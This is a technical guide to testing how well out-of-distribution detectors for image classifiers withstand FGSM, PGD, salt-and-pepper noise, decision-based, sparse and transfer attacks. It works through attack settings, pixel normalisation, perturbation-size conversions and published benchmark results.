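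Suppose all 784 gradient entries are 0.01 or −0.01. Then $\|g\|_1 = 7.84$ and $\|g\|_2 = 0.28$. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows a gain of 0.784, and an L2 limit of 1.0 allows 0.28. If one pixel has a gradient of 1 and the rest have 0, both norms equal 1, and the gains are 0.1 and 1.0. A detector whose score depends a little on every pixel is therefore more exposed to the L-infinity attack, and one that relies on a few pixels is more exposed to the L2 attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used the first case to explain why small changes have such large effects. The contributions from the pixels all have the same sign, so their sum grows with the number of pixels, whereas the contributions from random noise mostly cancel.

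The attack on a detector is then a single line for each norm:

$$\text{L-infinity:}\quad x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + d\,\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)\big), \qquad \text{L2:}\quad x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x + d\,\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big).$$

Clipping replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This matters a lot for images with a black background, like the shoe, because a black pixel can't get any darker. In the L2 version, the part of the budget assigned to darkening the background is wasted.

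When the score is linear, FGSM finds the best L-infinity perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. A perturbation of L-infinity size 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are only approximately linear, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

### PGD, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as a one-step attempt at the same maximization and PGD as the more powerful version with many steps. Aimed at a detector's score, PGD runs as follows:

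1. Start at $x^0 = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + u)$, where $u$ is a random perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient $g^t = \nabla_x s(x^t)$ at the current image.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$. For L-infinity, $y = x^t + d\,\alpha\,\text{sign}(g^t)$. For L2, $y = x^t + d\,\alpha\,g^t/\|g^t\|_2$.
4. Return to the allowed set. For L-infinity, clip each pixel of $y$ to the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. For L2, compute $\delta = y - x$ and, if $\|\delta\|_2 > \epsilon$, multiply $\delta$ by $\epsilon/\|\delta\|_2$.
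5. Clip the result to $[0,1]$ and call it $x^{t+1}$.
6. Go back to step 2 until $N$ steps are complete, then keep the image with the highest score found along the way (the lowest, for a score-lowering attack).

The projection in step 4 has to measure the change from the original image $x$, not from the previous iterate, or the perturbation will build up with every step. Published formulas sometimes omit this limit on the total change. In *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019), for example, the only projection in the L2 step is a clip to $[0,1]$. Code written directly from that formula would produce valid images but wouldn't limit the total change. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) includes both the clip and the limit in its L-infinity update.

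The clip in step 5 can't undo the projection, because the original image is already valid, so clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value. In the L2 attack, clipping can leave part of the budget unused, but PGD, unlike single-step FGSM, can use that part on other pixels in later steps.

### How a full-size step overshoots

Take a single pixel with an original value of 0.3, and suppose that changing it by $\delta$ gives the score

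$$s(\delta) = 5 + 8\delta - 20\delta^2,$$

with a threshold of 5.5. The slope at the start is 8, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full $\epsilon$. PGD, here with steps of 0.05 from the original image, recomputes the slope after every step. Its scores go from 5 to 5.35, 5.60, 5.75 and 5.80. At $\delta = 0.2$ the slope is zero and it stops.

| $\epsilon$ | FGSM score | System's response | PGD score | System's response |
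|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | Accepts | 5.6 | Accepts |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | Accepts | 5.8 | Accepts |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | Accepts | 5.8 | Accepts |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | Abstains | 5.8 | Accepts |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | Abstains | 5.8 | Accepts |

At $\epsilon = 0.4$, FGSM overshoots the peak so far that the score is no higher than when it started, and at 0.5 the score is lower. If many inputs behaved like this one, adversarial coverage under FGSM would fall as $\epsilon$ grew, and a tester could easily mistake that for robustness to large perturbations.

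With two pixels, a single step can also go in the wrong direction. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, with

$$s(a,b) = 5 + 4a - b + 20ab$$

and an L-infinity limit of 0.2. The gradient at the original image is $(4, -1)$, so FGSM brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, for a score of 5.2. PGD with steps of 0.1 starts the same way and reaches $(0.1, -0.1)$, but the gradient there is $(2, 1)$, so the second pixel turns round. The next points are $(0.2, 0)$, $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.2)$, with the projection holding the first pixel at its limit, and the final score is 6.4. No allowed change does better. Once the first pixel was brighter, brightening the second helped, which the gradient at the original image gave no hint of.

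Real networks have the same property. Mądry and colleagues found that as the perturbation size grew, the perturbations PGD produced correlated less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it.

Larger FGSM steps may achieve very little. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM gave classifier error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet for every perturbation limit $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32 (out of 255). PGD remains the usual choice for a harder test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used and powerful gradient-based attack, and says its advantage over FGSM is especially large on models trained to be robust.

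FGSM is still worth running because it needs only one gradient per image and will sometimes succeed on an image where PGD gets stuck. The worst-case count over attacks will include these successes.

### Choosing the settings for PGD

The number of steps and the step size have to be chosen together, because their product limits how far the attack can move each pixel. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) used 40 steps of 0.5/255 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which allows up to 20/255 of movement per pixel. The allowed range is 16/255 wide, from 8/255 below the original value to 8/255 above it, so a pixel that starts at one edge can reach the other in 32 steps, with eight left over. Ten steps of the same size could move each pixel by at most 5/255, so an attack that started from the original image would have an effective limit of 5/255, even if it were reported as 8/255.

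The step size is $\alpha = 2.5\,\epsilon/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule. The step lengths always add up to $2.5\,\epsilon$, slightly more than the $2\epsilon$ needed to cross the perturbation set, so taking more steps makes each one smaller.

If the steps are too large, PGD can overshoot as FGSM does. In the one-pixel example, a step of 0.08 would take PGD to 0.16 and then 0.24. It would then alternate between those two values, both of which score 5.768, and never reach 5.8. The shortfall is small here, but it could change the result for an input near the threshold.

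Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number of steps while following the rule. Under a score-raising attack on their own detector, which they had trained to resist such attacks, average AUROC was 80.15% with 5 steps, 79.59% with 40 and 79.56% with 120. Forty steps were enough for that detector. Another detector could need more, and checking this on a few hundred images before the main run takes little compute.

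**Random start and restarts.** A random start moves the attack away from the original image, where the gradient may be flat or misleading. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and the tester keeps the best result for each image. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a handful of restarts is usually enough. But they measured a classifier's loss, and a detector's score could have a less regular shape.

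Restarts multiply the computation an attack needs. For 1,000 images, FGSM takes 1,000 gradient computations, while PGD with 40 steps and five starts takes 200,000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a single random start throughout. They used 10 attack steps against most of the detectors in their comparison but 100 against their own, so the comparison, if anything, disadvantaged their method.

**The function to climb.** The obvious choice is the score itself, but a maximum softmax probability close to 1 is almost flat. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead used the raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

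$$L(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k.$$

$L$ is smallest when all the outputs are equal and grows as one output rises above the others. In the three-digit network, $L$ is 1.41 for the shoe, whose outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and 4.34 for the perturbed shoe, whose outputs are 0, 1 and 7. A score-raising attack maximizes $L$ and a score-lowering attack minimizes it.

The function $L$ suits any score that depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its probability. It is wrong for an evidential detector because, like the softmax score, it stays the same when all the raw outputs rise by the same amount. For that detector, the tester should run gradient ascent on the total evidence instead. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on $L$ may also overestimate the robustness of detectors that measure distances between a network's internal features. When they tested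 a detector with a separate output for "OOD", they attacked that output directly.

It is also easy to get the sign wrong, particularly with formulas from papers where a high score means OOD, such as the one by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. If the sign is reversed, an attack meant to raise the score pushes the shoe further below the threshold, which makes the detector look robust. Printing the mean score before and after a few steps will catch the mistake.

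### Attack the raw pixels

For most image networks, the code first normalises pixel values between 0 and 1 by subtracting a mean $m$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attack's strength is specified in pixel units, applying the attack after that step uses the wrong units. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a change of 8/255 in a normalised value is a change of only 2/255 in the pixel, so the attack is four times weaker than reported.

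Clipping to $[0,1]$ in the normalised space would also ruin the image. If $m = 0.5$, the normalised values from 0 to 1 correspond to pixels from 0.5 to 0.75, so clipping would turn everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey and take the image far outside the allowed set.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoided both errors by converting the images in the OpenOOD benchmark back to values between 0 and 1, attacking and clipping them in that range, and normalising the result before passing it to the detector. Making normalisation the first layer of the network has the same effect, because gradients are then taken with respect to raw pixels. Some code instead rescales pixels to between −1 and 1, which makes any given $\epsilon$ half as large relative to the full range. In every case, the safest check is to convert the finished images to raw pixels and compute the largest change and the lowest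 and highest values.

### Sixteen detectors and four attacks on the classifier

A carefully run attack can still have the wrong target. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained classifier without changing it. The attacks altered ID images to fool the classifier, ignoring the detector, and the detector was supposed to flag the results as OOD. The benchmark therefore measures how well a detector flags adversarial examples, but provides little evidence about whether an attacker could get OOD inputs accepted.

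FGSM and PGD used L-infinity limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool, an L2 attack, treats the boundary between classes as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. Masked PGD changes only a randomly placed square, 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR and 60 by 60 on ImageNet. It has no limit on how much those pixels can change, so a person can see the change.

The tables below give results for four of the detectors. Softmax is the maximum softmax probability. KNN measures how far an image's internal features are from those of its nearest training images. MDS uses the Mahalanobis distance from the features to the average for each class, which accounts for how the features vary together. RMDS does the same but subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data. Each CIFAR-10 cell gives the share of attacked images accepted at the 95% threshold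 (FPR95), followed by AUROC, both in percent.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Attack success | Softmax | KNN | MDS | RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.88 | 99.34 / 43.62 | 64.91 / 69.18 | 47.81 / 84.48 | 49.03 / 82.70 |
| FGSM | 59.21 | 67.16 / 81.14 | 61.23 / 82.08 | 64.24 / 79.22 | 68.03 / 80.66 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 39.78 / 86.85 | 38.78 / 85.84 | 54.04 / 79.60 | 43.26 / 85.75 |
| Masked PGD | 68.06 | 82.76 / 74.68 | 76.02 / 75.02 | 78.25 / 69.86 | 77.05 / 75.84 |

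On ImageNet the differences in AUROC are larger:

| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | Attack success | Softmax | KNN | MDS | RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.97 | 4.08 | 55.74 | 99.95 | 95.23 |
| FGSM | 93.33 | 70.45 | 68.43 | 52.93 | 73.33 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 60.76 | 58.09 | 49.18 | 65.11 |
| Masked PGD | 98.48 | 22.21 | 48.40 | 89.98 | 50.99 |

The softmax detector did worst against PGD and better against DeepFool, though both attacks fooled the classifier almost every time. PGD tends to move an image far into the wrong class, where the classifier's confidence is high again, while DeepFool stops close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

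The FGSM results are harder to interpret than the PGD results because FGSM changed the label on only 59.21% of the CIFAR-10 images. If the detection figures cover all the attacked images, about 41% of the FGSM set consists of failed attacks, which a detector may correctly accept. In that case, either attack could have caused more undetected errors, even though the MDS detector accepted 64.24% of the FGSM images and only 47.81% of the PGD images. The share both misclassified and accepted could be anywhere from 23.45% to 59.21% for FGSM, and it is almost exactly 47.8% for PGD. If the figures cover only successful attacks, the FGSM set is limited to images on which the classifier was easier to fool. Lorenz and colleagues advise against using FGSM to evaluate detectors, because its single step makes it less effective than PGD.

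On ImageNet, MDS had an AUROC of 99.95% under PGD but 52.93% under FGSM. Failed attacks can't explain this gap, because FGSM succeeded 93.33% of the time. PGD probably pushes the internal features far from any class average, which makes them easy for a distance-based detector to flag. An attacker who knew about the detector would avoid this. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used PGD to attack the score of a Mahalanobis detector built on a different network, a vision transformer, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. Its AUROC fell from 99.5% to 13.6% when they attacked the ID images and to 49.5% when they attacked the OOD images.

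They also compared the two targets on OSAD, a defence that its designers had tested only with attacks on the classifier. OSAD's detection AUROC was 81.3% when they attacked the classifier and 54.4% when they attacked the detector. Classification accuracy, however, was lower under the attack on the classifier (41.9%) than under the attack on the detector (77.7%).

Lyons Keenan and colleagues (2025) also ran PGD against each of the seven detectors they compared, using the 40-step setting. One of these, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to assign equal probabilities to all classes on extra OOD images, but does not train on attacked images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its AUROC fell from 90.63% to 0.18% under a score-raising attack, so nearly every attacked OOD image scored higher than nearly every ID image. ALOE, which does train on attacked images, fell from 73.78%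 to 53.70%.

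## Running salt-and-pepper noise and other attacks without gradients

Salt-and-pepper noise needs no gradient, so a tester can run it on any system that returns an answer or an abstention, even if the system's code is secret. The name refers to two procedures, one that corrupts each image once and one that keeps drawing new noise until the system makes a mistake. A detector can look robust under one procedure and fail under the other.

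### One-off corruption and noise search

A one-off corruption with noise fraction $p$ takes three steps:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. Set the pixel to black if $u < p/2$ and to white if $u \geq 1 - p/2$. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Give the finished image to the system once, and record whether it accepts or abstains.

NRTK's *SaltAndPepperNoisePerturber* lets the user set the fraction of pixels to corrupt (5% by default), the balance between white and black, and the random seed. It needs no information from the system being tested, so a tester can give the same corrupted images to every detector.

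A noise search uses the system's decisions as it goes. These steps follow Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019):

1. Set the upper limit on the noise fraction to 1.
2. Divide the range from 0 to the limit into equal steps, and start with the smallest fraction.
3. Draw fresh noise at that fraction, as in the one-off corruption.
4. If the noisy image is no closer to the original than the best success so far, skip it and go to the next fraction.
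5. Otherwise, ask the system for its decision. If the system doesn't err, go to the next fraction.
6. If it does err, save the image as the best success, lower the limit to 1.2 times the current fraction, and return to step 2 for another pass.
7. After ten passes, return the best success.

The limit in step 6 stays a little above the successful fraction because a higher fraction sometimes produces a smaller change. For a picture of a shoe, "err" means that the system accepts it. The search needs only the system's decisions, but it may need thousands of them. Baidu's code tries up to 784 fractions per pass on a 28-by-28 image, so ten passes could take 7,840 queries. By default, the code stops at the first success, so a tester who wants the smallest successful change has to turn that setting off.

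The one-off corruption shows how a detector copes with noise that arrives by accident, for example from a faulty sensor. The search is an attack because it shows whether someone who can keep trying will find noise that works. Suppose a detector accepts 2% of clothing images after a single corruption. Perhaps it always accepts 2% of the images and never accepts the rest. Or perhaps each image has a 2% chance of acceptance every time the noise changes, in which case 100 independent draws succeed on an image with probability

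$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

The corruption test gives the same result in both cases, but the search would distinguish them. Any report of a search result should therefore include the number of draws allowed.

A search for noise that raises the score also has to test small fractions of pixels carefully, because heavy noise often makes an image look less familiar. The system might accept a shoe at 3% noise and reject it at 30%. A binary search, which assumes that more noise always works better, could miss the success at 3%.

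### Checking the settings in Foolbox

Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, contains a noise search, but its documentation describes the goal as misclassification, which is wrong for an OOD input. If the tester labels the shoe "seven" and the network already classifies it as a two, the attack counts as a success before adding any noise, even if the detector rejects the image. The success criterion has to be $s(x') \geq \tau$ instead.

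Settings also differ between Foolbox versions. According to *Decision-based attacks*, the documentation for version 2.3.0, the attack defaults to 100 noise fractions and 10 repetitions. It measures perturbation size by mean squared distance, which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of values, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The current documentation gives a default of 1,000 steps and names no norm for this attack, although many other attacks in the library have "L2" or "Linf" in their names. It is safest to compute the L0 and L2 sizes from the finished images and report them with the library version.

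On colour images, the current version applies the same noise to all channels by default, so a corrupted pixel becomes pure black or white. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, 5% noise corrupts about 51 pixels but changes up to 153 channel values. Anyone reporting an L0 size should therefore specify whether it counts pixels or values.

A noise search can produce a whole curve from one run. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks* separates attacks that need a size limit in advance, such as FGSM and PGD, from those that search for the smallest successful change. The library runs a smallest-change attack once per image and compares the result with each limit being tested. Adversarial coverage at size $\epsilon$ is the share of images for which the smallest successful change found is no larger than $\epsilon$. This curve can't fall as $\epsilon$ grows, unlike the FGSM results in the one-pixel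 example. It may still be too low at a particular size because the search spread its queries over many sizes.

### What random noise can and cannot do

Random noise is a weak attack for its length. Let $\delta$ have L2 length $\epsilon$ and point in a random direction, in an image with $d$ values. Under the linear approximation, it changes the score by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. The average change is zero, because positive and negative contributions are equally likely. The squared entries of $\delta$ average $\epsilon^2/d$, so

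$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i g_i\delta_i\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{\epsilon^2\|g\|_2^2}{d}, \qquad \text{typical change} = \frac{\epsilon\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d}.$$

The best L2 perturbation of the same length gains $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. That factor is 28 for MNIST ($d = 784$) and about 55 for CIFAR-10 ($d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$).

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a version of this result for linear classifiers, showing that, to change the label with a given probability, random noise must be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds that the gap is typically of this order, including for a deep network on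 ImageNet. These papers all study classifiers' labels. The same reasoning applies to a detector's score where the score is roughly linear, but the score may not be roughly linear over a change as large as turning a black pixel white.

Drawing new noise many times doesn't close a gap this wide. If the changes in score follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Matching the best L2 perturbation on MNIST would take a draw 28 standard deviations above the average. A noise search can therefore succeed on inputs that already score close to the threshold, but its failure on other inputs is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

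Salt-and-pepper noise differs from noise in a random direction, however, because its effect on each pixel depends on how bright the pixel was. The average change to a pixel with value $x_i$ is

$$\frac{p}{2}(1 - x_i) + \frac{p}{2}(0 - x_i) = p\Big(\frac12 - x_i\Big).$$

On average, the noise pulls each pixel towards mid-grey. On a black background, only the salt has any effect, so the image gets brighter. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image were black, 5% noise would hit about 39 pixels but change only about 20 of them, from black to white.

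This brightening can make the noise much more effective than we would expect from the square-root argument. Take an all-black image whose 784 gradient entries are all 0.01, and apply 10% noise, which turns about 39 pixels white. The score rises by $39 \times 0.01 = 0.39$. The change has length $\sqrt{39} \approx 6.24$, and the best L2 perturbation of that length would raise the score by $0.28 \times 6.24 \approx 1.75$, only 4.5 times as much. If half the gradient entries were −0.01 instead, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the noise would typically change the score by about 0.06.

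A tester can check whether brightness explains a result by brightening the clean images evenly by the same average amount as the noise does. For an image of a shoe with an average pixel value of 0.3, 10% noise raises the average by $0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.02$. If the system also accepts most of the evenly brightened images, the detector is vulnerable to the change in brightness, and isolated pixels have little to do with it.

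Salt-and-pepper noise can also produce images that a small L-infinity attack can't. With a limit of 8/255, PGD can't turn a black pixel white, however many steps it takes. If a detector was trained only on L-infinity attacks of that size, its training images may not have included isolated white pixels, and noise can help show how it behaves on them. Noise also doesn't use the detector's gradients, so it offers a rough check for gradient masking.

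### Detectors under rising noise

In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of detector while raising the share of corrupted pixels step by step. Their in-distribution data were synthetic greyscale images, 40 by 40 pixels, half of which showed a bright spot on a noisy background. The network estimated how strong the spot was.

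One detector was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. Ancell and colleagues drew the weights 100 times for each image and measured how much the predictions varied. They treated a large spread as a sign of an unfamiliar image and set the threshold so that the network would flag about 5% of clean ID images. The other detector was the discriminator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, imitates the training images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitations from real ones.

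Both detectors flagged more images as the noise increased. Averaged over five training runs, their detection rates were comparable except between 5% and 30% corruption (80 to 480 pixels in these images). Testing only heavy noise would not have revealed this difference. The Bayesian network performed worse than the discriminator on images blended with ImageNet photographs, even though the two performed similarly on heavy noise.

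This was a one-off corruption test on ID images, and the detectors were supposed to flag the corrupted images. The test did not include a search for noise that the detectors would accept, and Ancell and colleagues left adversarial attacks on the Bayesian detector to future work.

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reports a similar test of how well several detectors separated clean CIFAR-10 images from copies with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every value. The original evidential network scored 53.15% at the lightest of three noise levels and 68.75% at the heaviest. The paper's own method went from 62.16% to 98.59%. Both detectors did better as the noise grew, whereas detectors usually do worse as a gradient attack gets stronger. The noise made the images less familiar, and no attacker was choosing it to fool the detectors.

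A detector that handles severe corruption well may still be easy to attack. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on corruptions and adversarial examples, with ImageNet as ID data. The corruptions were blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness changes, all at the highest of five intensities. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the softmax detector's AUROC was 86.71% on the corrupted images but only 61.17% on the adversarial ones, even though the attacks targeted only the classifier.

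### Searches that use feedback

After each failure, the noise search discards the whole pattern, including any pixels that helped. A *query-based random search* instead makes a small random change, queries the detector for the new score, and keeps the change only if the score has moved in the right direction.

Suppose a mid-grey image has 784 gradient entries, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01. Setting one pixel to black or white raises or lowers the score by 0.005. Noise on 39 random pixels typically changes the score by about 0.03, and the best of 78 such patterns gains about 0.075. An attack that tries one pixel at a time and keeps only the helpful changes needs about 78 queries to find 39 of them. It gains $39 \times 0.005 = 0.195$, more than twice as much as the best noise pattern, with the same number of queries and changed pixels.

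This kind of search needs the score. When the system reveals only whether it accepts or abstains, a tester can use a *decision-based attack*. The Boundary Attack in Foolbox starts from an image that already succeeds and moves it towards the original, keeping only steps where it still succeeds. By default, it creates the starting image by blending the original with random noise, which a good detector may never accept. When the original is a shoe, a real image of a seven is a better starting point because the system already accepts it. The attack then looks for an accepted image as close to the shoe as possible. This takes a lot of compute, with a default maximum of 25,000 steps per image.

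HopSkipJump, another decision-based attack, estimates the direction of a gradient from the system's decisions on nearby images. In Foolbox 2.3.0, a single estimate may use up to 10,000 queries. Both attacks can show whether a detector is easy to fool even when PGD finds no adversarial example, so they are a stronger test than random noise.

Foolbox's Pointwise Attack can also improve a noise search, with less computation. It takes a noisy image that fools the detector and moves each value as far back towards the original as it can while the image still fools the detector. The final perturbation can be much smaller, because many of the pixels that the noise changed may not have helped fool the detector.

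Like salt-and-pepper noise, *sparse attacks* change a limited number of pixels, but they choose the pixels and their new values to do harm. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) shows one example that changes 0.04% of an image's pixels, all of them clearly visible, and another that changes 2.7% without a person noticing. On a 28-by-28 image, 2.7% is 21 pixels. A detector that withstands noise on 39 random pixels could still fail when an attacker chooses which 21 pixels to change.

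Some sparse attacks use gradients, usually through a smooth approximation to the number of changed pixels. Others rely on queries. The ImageNet examples in *Code of Sparse-RS* allow 150 changed pixels, with 10,000 queries per image to cause any wrong label and 100,000 to cause a particular one. A tester attacking a detector would replace the classifier's loss with the detector's score and report both the number of queries and the number of changed pixels.

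A *transfer attack* searches for a perturbation without querying the target. The tester trains or downloads another model, called a surrogate, runs PGD on it, and gives the resulting images to the target. Because the gradients come from the surrogate, the attack can still be run when the target's own gradients are useless. However, a perturbation made for one model may have little effect on another.

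Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured that loss for classifiers. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with PGD and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.05. They then tested each classifier on the images made to attack it and on those made to attack the other. The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD, direct | PGD, transferred | AutoAttack, direct | AutoAttack, transferred |
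|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.2 | 39.3 | 68.0 | 28.2 | 43.3 |
| Vision transformer | 85.3 | 0.4 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 65.8 |

PGD reduced the vision transformer's accuracy to almost zero when it attacked the model directly, but transferred images lowered it by only about eight percentage points. A transfer attack can therefore reveal a weakness, but its failure is poor evidence of robustness. If transferred images do more damage than direct ones with the same perturbation size, the direct attack was probably too weak. When a transfer attack is used to test a detector, it should raise the same kind of OOD score on the surrogate as the target uses, since fooling the surrogate's classifier may leave that score too low.

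Recent tests of OOD detectors provide less evidence about these attacks than about PGD, the main attack in the comparisons by Lyons Keenan and colleagues (2025) and Stoica and colleagues (2026). However, Barker and colleagues (2026) included salt-and-pepper noise in their test of evidential detectors. None of these results can replace running a query-based or sparse attack on the detector intended for use.

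*Foolbox* (2017) recommends running as many minimum-perturbation attacks as possible and using the smallest successful perturbation as the estimate for each image. This only works within one norm, so a tester who uses several norms needs a separate result for each.

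## Choosing perturbation sizes and reading the curve

Before plotting several attacks on one graph, a tester has to know how their sizes compare. If an attack changes $k$ of an image's values by at most $m$ each, the L2 length of the change is at most $m\sqrt{k}$. This bound is enough for most conversions.

On MNIST, an L2 limit of 1.0 allows either a change of 0.036 in every pixel or a change from black to white in one pixel. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values to change by up to 0.0314, so the L2 length can reach $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$.

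Salt-and-pepper noise takes a little more work. At 1%, it hits about 10 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 31 values. A value $x$ becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its squared change averages

$$\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (1-x)^2,$$

which is 0.25 for mid-grey and 0.5 for black or white. Over $0.01 \times 3072 = 30.72$ values, the squared length averages between 7.68 and 15.36, so the length is typically about 2.8 to 3.9. Noise on one pixel in a hundred is therefore roughly twice as long as the longest perturbation PGD can use at 8/255, though PGD is far more likely to fool a detector. Length measures how much the image changed, not how well the attacker chose the change.

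| Images | Allowed change | Largest change to one value | L2 length | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 limit of 1.0 | 1.0 | up to 1.0 | up to 784 |
| MNIST | L-infinity limit of 0.1 | 0.1 | up to 2.8 | up to 784 |
| MNIST | 5% noise | up to 1.0 | about 3.1 to 4.4 | about 39 or fewer |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 0.031 | up to 1.74 | up to 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% noise | up to 1.0 | about 2.8 to 3.9 | about 31 or fewer |

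These conversions don't turn a result in one norm into a result in another. Let $C^*_2$ and $C^*_\infty$ be the true worst-case coverage under L2 and L-infinity limits. Every perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ also has an L-infinity size of at most $\epsilon$, and every perturbation of L-infinity size $\epsilon$ has an L2 length of at most $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ in an image with $d$ values. So

$$C^*_2(\epsilon) \;\leq\; C^*_\infty(\epsilon) \;\leq\; C^*_2(\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon).$$

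On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity result at 8/255 lies between the L2 results at 0.031 and 1.74. A detector could easily be almost unaffected at the smaller L2 size and useless at the larger.

Curves can share an axis if their attacks use the same norm, pixel scale and image size. FGSM and PGD with L-infinity limits belong on one graph, PGD with an L2 limit on another, and noise on a third, where the horizontal axis shows the share of corrupted pixels. Image size matters because a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 12.2, seven times as much as on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives each norm its own curve and notes that a classifier that resists small changes across the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few values.

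### Choosing the grid

A short first run can show where the sizes should go:

1. Measure coverage with no attack, which gives the point at $\epsilon = 0$.
2. On one or two hundred images, run the attack at sizes that double, such as 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 16/255.
3. Wherever coverage differs by more than about ten percentage points between neighbouring sizes, add a size in between.
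4. If coverage is still rising at the largest size, keep going.
5. Run the full set of images at every size on the final list, using the same list for every detector in the comparison.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) similarly ran its L-infinity tests on the steep part of the curve. For each classifier and attack scenario, it used the perturbation size at which the best attack left about 50% accuracy. This works well for comparing attacks on one model, but comparing two detectors requires using the same sizes for both.

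A grid of perturbation sizes that starts too high can miss the steep part of the curve. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, increased the L-infinity limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and found almost no change in attack success. With full access to the model, the attacks succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time on convolutional networks and 99.5% to 100% on vision transformers. The attacks may have already saturated at 2/255, with most of the rise happening below it. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's conclusion that perturbation size and attack success are decoupled.

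Perturbation size also has a practical lower limit. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest change that reliably survives saving. If a detector already accepts nearly everything at that size, testing smaller perturbations matters only for attackers who can feed unrounded values directly into the network.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends increasing the perturbation limit until attacks succeed on every input. With a large enough limit, the attacker can replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails is probably faulty. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image uniformly grey.

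The curve matters to an operator only up to the perturbation size at which a person can no longer recognise the shoe. Beyond that size, the attacked image may really look like a seven, and accepting it isn't clearly a mistake. No formula gives this limit, so the tester should look at a sample of attacked images and mark it on the graph. Larger sizes are still useful for checking the attack.

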